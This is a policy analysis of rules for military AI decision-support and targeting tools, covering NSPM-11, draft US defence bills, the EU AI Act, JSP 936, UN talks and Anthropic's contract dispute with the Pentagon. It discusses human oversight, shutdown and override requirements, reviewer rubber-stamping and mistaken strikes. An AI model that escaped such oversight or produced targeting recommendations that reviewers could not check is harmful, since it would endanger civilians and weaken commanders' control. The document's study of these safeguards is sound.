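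Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service". That may be too harsh, since the memorandum also orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum on the limits of AI. Both could help reviewers, depending on what officials put in them.

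### The official case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for fast adoption in a January 2026 AI strategy. Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan, "speed wins", and its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a system does not reliably do what its users intend.

NSPM-11 justifies its policy by saying that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with bureaucracy and let the military become dependent on single suppliers, while competitors deployed their own systems with little regard for human oversight. It also says that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians.

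The Minab strike gives this argument some support. The analyst's 2019 note might have reached the commanders through a modern target database linked to other intelligence tools. An army that waits for a thoroughly proven tool keeps using the old one, and nobody may be counting the old tool's errors.

An army can adopt software quickly without making each decision quickly. It could install a new targeting tool within a month and still give every reviewer 20 minutes per recommendation. The slogan does not distinguish between faster adoption and faster decisions, and the evidence from Minab supports only faster adoption. The Pentagon's review reportedly blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as well as old data. Supporting the claim about which risks are greater would also require error rates, which the Pentagon has not published for its current tools.

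The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. For a tool that errs 5 per cent of the time, a trial would need at least 2,300 hours of review to detect a rise from 40 to 55 per cent in the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch. Ten analysts working eight hours a day could do that in 29 days. A serious trial could therefore fit within the goal, but only if the staff and test cases were ready before the system's release.

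### What Congress has required and may add

Congress has already ordered some testing of decision-support tools. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defence law requires a Pentagon team to write, by June 2027, a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028, almost two years after the Minab strike.

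A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users, but a specialised tool that 300 analysts use to nominate people for strikes would not. Congress also set no minimum performance standard, so the department could assess a tool, find that it performs badly and keep using it.

Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a section of the annual defence bill that requires intelligence agency heads to track the efficacy, fairness, transparency and lawfulness of their AI, among other qualities. An agency that followed it would have to notice if a courier model mostly flagged innocent people, but would not have to explain the freight broker's score to her or to a judge.

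The House draft of the 2027 bill contains the clearest American text on decision support. The May 2026 version covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, and specifically mentions target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. The Pentagon would have a year to issue policies on operator intervention, overrides, auditing, tracing and training. It would also have to set procedures for redeploying a tool after a material change to its model or data. The Pentagon would tell Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

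Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* contrasts this plan with Directive 3000.09, which focuses on the decisions people make when using an autonomous weapon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a later House version also requires procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

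The May text leaves nearly all the substance to the Pentagon. Requirements must be "appropriate" or "combat-effective", but the text sets no minimum review time and no limit on a reviewer's workload, so a policy that allowed 72 seconds per target might comply. Operations could also continue unchanged while officials wrote the new rules.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in the draft it finished in June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require covered systems to let people supervise them, intervene or shut them down, and take manual control when something fails. The systems would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record "target selection data and logic". The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. This year's budget request would cut that office's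 funding by two-thirds.

The draft also creates a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The false report about the Chinese ship would presumably belong there, as would a strike on the yard that an analyst stopped at the last moment. Investigators learn of few near misses today because nobody is hurt or complains.

Records of the data behind a target would let an inspector find the six-year-old entry for the yard. It is less clear what counts as the "logic". If the tool follows a written rule, the army can keep a copy of it, but with a neural network it would have to keep the exact version and its inputs so that investigators could rerun it. A language model's written account of its own reasons would be a poor substitute for the saved model and inputs.

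Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The Republican majority accepted the provision, which largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, had asked the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to ensure that no operator is "reduced to rubber-stamping a machine’s recommendations" (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Records of review times would reveal rubber-stamping, but preventing it would require a limit on operators' workload.

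None of these drafts is law. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the version the House passed in July. On that date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still awaiting introduction, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported unresolved differences. Negotiators can drop or rewrite a committee's provisions, so the duties in the House and Senate drafts become binding only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

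### European rules and their exemptions

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the fullest legal description of human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the systems. The design must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

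When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the system's logs must record who they were. This check could catch many false matches, but only if the reviewers judge independently. National or EU law can waive the two-person requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and these are among the authorities most likely to use such systems.

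People affected by some decisions based on high-risk systems can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. National authorities enforce the Act, and a company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act does apply if an army lends its face-matching software to the police to investigate ordinary crime. An intelligence service that uses the same software to build a watchlist is exempt, though European court rulings on surveillance may still apply.

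Governments justify the exemption by pointing out that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that military operations have their own body of law. That explains why the EU did not regulate targeting tools, but the law of armed conflict has no equivalent to Article 14's human oversight requirement. A supplier that sells similar software to a police force and an army may have to design the police version for human oversight, while the army gets whatever its contract specifies.

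The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has similar gaps. It excludes national defence and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect human rights law. Where the convention applies, states must ensure that authorities document enough about an AI system for affected people to challenge decisions based on it. A conference of member governments monitors compliance, and the convention has no court of its own.

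Britain's Ministry of Defence has gone further with an internal directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dated November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons, so it covers decision-support tools. Relevant staff must appropriately understand a system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to do so. Project teams assess and record ethical risks and refer serious ones to senior officials or ministers. Each major part of the ministry appoints an officer responsible for compliance.

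JSP 936 shows that an armed force can write its own rules on human oversight and explainability. The weakness is that the UK Ministry of Defence also judges whether it has followed them. An analyst who cannot tell why a tool flagged a yard could complain to the responsible officer, but people living near it could not.

### Geneva and the case for a moratorium

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

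These rules will probably not cover tools that only advise, so diplomats have to decide whether decision support needs separate talks. One reason to keep the subjects apart is that decision support includes almost everything a headquarters does with software, even fuel planning, so adding it could stall talks that have only just produced a result. The UN is also discussing military AI more broadly, and the Red Cross sent its 2025 submission on decision support to that discussion.

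The argument for joining the two categories is that a system can easily move between them. A Patriot battery changes category when its crew switches between the mode that requires human approval to fire and the one that doesn't. If a treaty restricted only weapons that act without approval, an army could comply by adding an officer who approves every target in a few seconds, much as companies can escape parts of European data protection law. A short clause could reduce this risk by stating that approval counts only if the person has the time, information and authority to refuse.

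Human Rights Watch went further and called for a moratorium in 2026. The case for stopping before writing rules is that people killed in a mistaken strike cannot be compensated. Armed forces have published no trials showing that their reviewers catch the tools' errors, and they could resume using the tools once they had such evidence. A pause would also put the burden of proof on the people who have the data.

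A broad ban would be very difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the software that ranks targets may run on the same servers as the software that orders spare parts. A government that cheated would gain an advantage over those that complied. A broad ban could also remove tools that protect civilians. The changes to Maven after Minab include software that flags anomalies in the evidence for a target, and an army that switched it off would go back to relying entirely on busy analysts and old entries.

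A narrower pause would avoid part of this difficulty. Governments could suspend tools that nominate individual people for attack, as Lavender reportedly did, and keep those that check for schools or compare satellite images. A country's own courts and inspectors could verify the suspension, though other countries still could not easily do so. One remaining objection is that analysts who nominate people without a tool also make mistakes, and nobody has published a comparison of the two methods.

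The instruments differ most in whether they cover advice at all:

| Instrument | Does it cover decision support? | Review it demands | Explanation or record | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Only as part of a weapon | "Appropriate" human judgement | Interface that trained operators understand | Pentagon; waiver notices go to Congress |
| 2024 US framework (rescinded) | Yes, including surveillance | Trained overseers for high-impact uses | Yearly list of uses; warning on reports based solely on AI | The agencies |
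| NSPM-11 | Yes | Accountable commanders, no set procedure | None for single outputs | President and agency heads |
| 2026 US defence law | Yes, with at least 500 users | None for single outputs | Assessment of each major system by January 2028 | Pentagon, with briefings to Congress |
| House draft for 2027 | Yes, by name | Intervention and override | Auditing and tracing | Pentagon, with reports to Congress |
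| Senate draft for 2027 | Military AI, with most detail on weapons | Supervision, intervention, manual control | Target-selection data and logic; incidents | Pentagon, including its test office |
| EU AI Act | Not for purely military or national security use | Trained overseers; two people for biometric matches | Logs; reasons for some decisions | National authorities, with fines |
| Council of Europe convention | Not for defence; optional for national security | Oversight suited to the risk | Enough to challenge a decision | Member governments |
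| JSP 936 | Yes | Assigned human responsibility | Staff can understand outputs; risk records | UK Ministry of Defence |

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can try to set limits by contract where the law sets none. Early in 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude runs inside Maven, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm from defence work.

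In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The designations rest on different laws, so neither ruling cancels the other, and neither court had to decide whether such limits are a good idea.

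Other suppliers accepted broader terms. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in February to allow all lawful uses. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that month also allowed all lawful purposes, but it barred the department from letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own where law or policy requires human control. It also contained language against domestic surveillance, which OpenAI strengthened in March, and OpenAI kept control of its safety filters. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose in a classified contract. Under that contract, the system was not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no veto over lawful operations.

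A contractual limit that refers to existing policy depends on what that policy requires, and the policy can change. NSPM-11 ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 three months after OpenAI signed its contract. OpenAI maintained that the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen them. If so, the company has a firmer limit than the words "all lawful purposes" suggest, but outsiders have seen only extracts of the contract.

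### Whether a company should set limits

As part of Anthropic's case, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person. A manufacturer that knows its product fails at a task has good reason to refuse to sell it for that task, and an engineer who kept quiet about the failures would rightly be blamed after an accident.

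He also argued that the law has not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into detailed pictures of millions of people's lives. A promise to obey the law therefore protects people less than it used to. Contracts are also voluntary, so a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can buy from another.

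The Pentagon replied that existing law and policy already restrict these uses, and that the armed forces, under elected leaders, must decide how to fight within the law. Voters can't remove the head of a software company as they can a president. NSPM-11 expresses the same concern in the phrase "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command". A practical objection is that a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask whether a supplier regards a particular drone as fully autonomous, and that a force with five suppliers might have to follow five different definitions.

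The memorandum therefore requires agencies to prevent companies from blocking, disabling or degrading a system that forces depend on, or from materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although waivers of up to a year are allowed. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring tells its clients that it expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

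Reviewers should share the concern about silent changes. If a supplier replaced the vision model overnight, the army's test results would no longer apply to the tool it was using, and analysts would not know which mistakes to expect. But a company can agree to a limit in writing without being able to switch the system off. If the government breaks the agreement, the company can go to court or decline to renew. The appeals court's reasoning about Anthropic's influence over its models is a much better argument against remote control than against a written limit.

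The democratic objection is harder to answer, and it is strongest where Congress has considered a use and allowed it, and weaker where Congress has not acted. ARI warned in its letter that without legislation, the rules would be left to contractors, technology companies and officials. A statute on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons would settle the matter with more authority than a chief executive or defence secretary could. Until Congress passes one, a company that refuses a use at least makes the disagreement public, though it also imposes its own view on a question that belongs to voters.

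Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans would not have restricted most of the recommendations that tools like Maven make. When a model proposes the yard as a target, a commander still approves the strike, and a model that scores phone users in Pakistan does not surveil Americans. Both sides could have accepted the limits without changing the Minab strike, the false report about the ship or the freight broker's score.

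Other contract terms would help reviewers more without giving the supplier a say over operations. A contract could require the supplier to disclose known faults, report both kinds of error for each type of terrain, keep old versions available for investigators to rerun, and show the date and origin of every source on the reviewer's screen. NSPM-11 permits all of these terms, since it calls for rigorous testing and forbids only powers that would let a company interfere with a system. For the yard, the most useful clause would have required the supplier to disclose that its training images included no drilling rigs.
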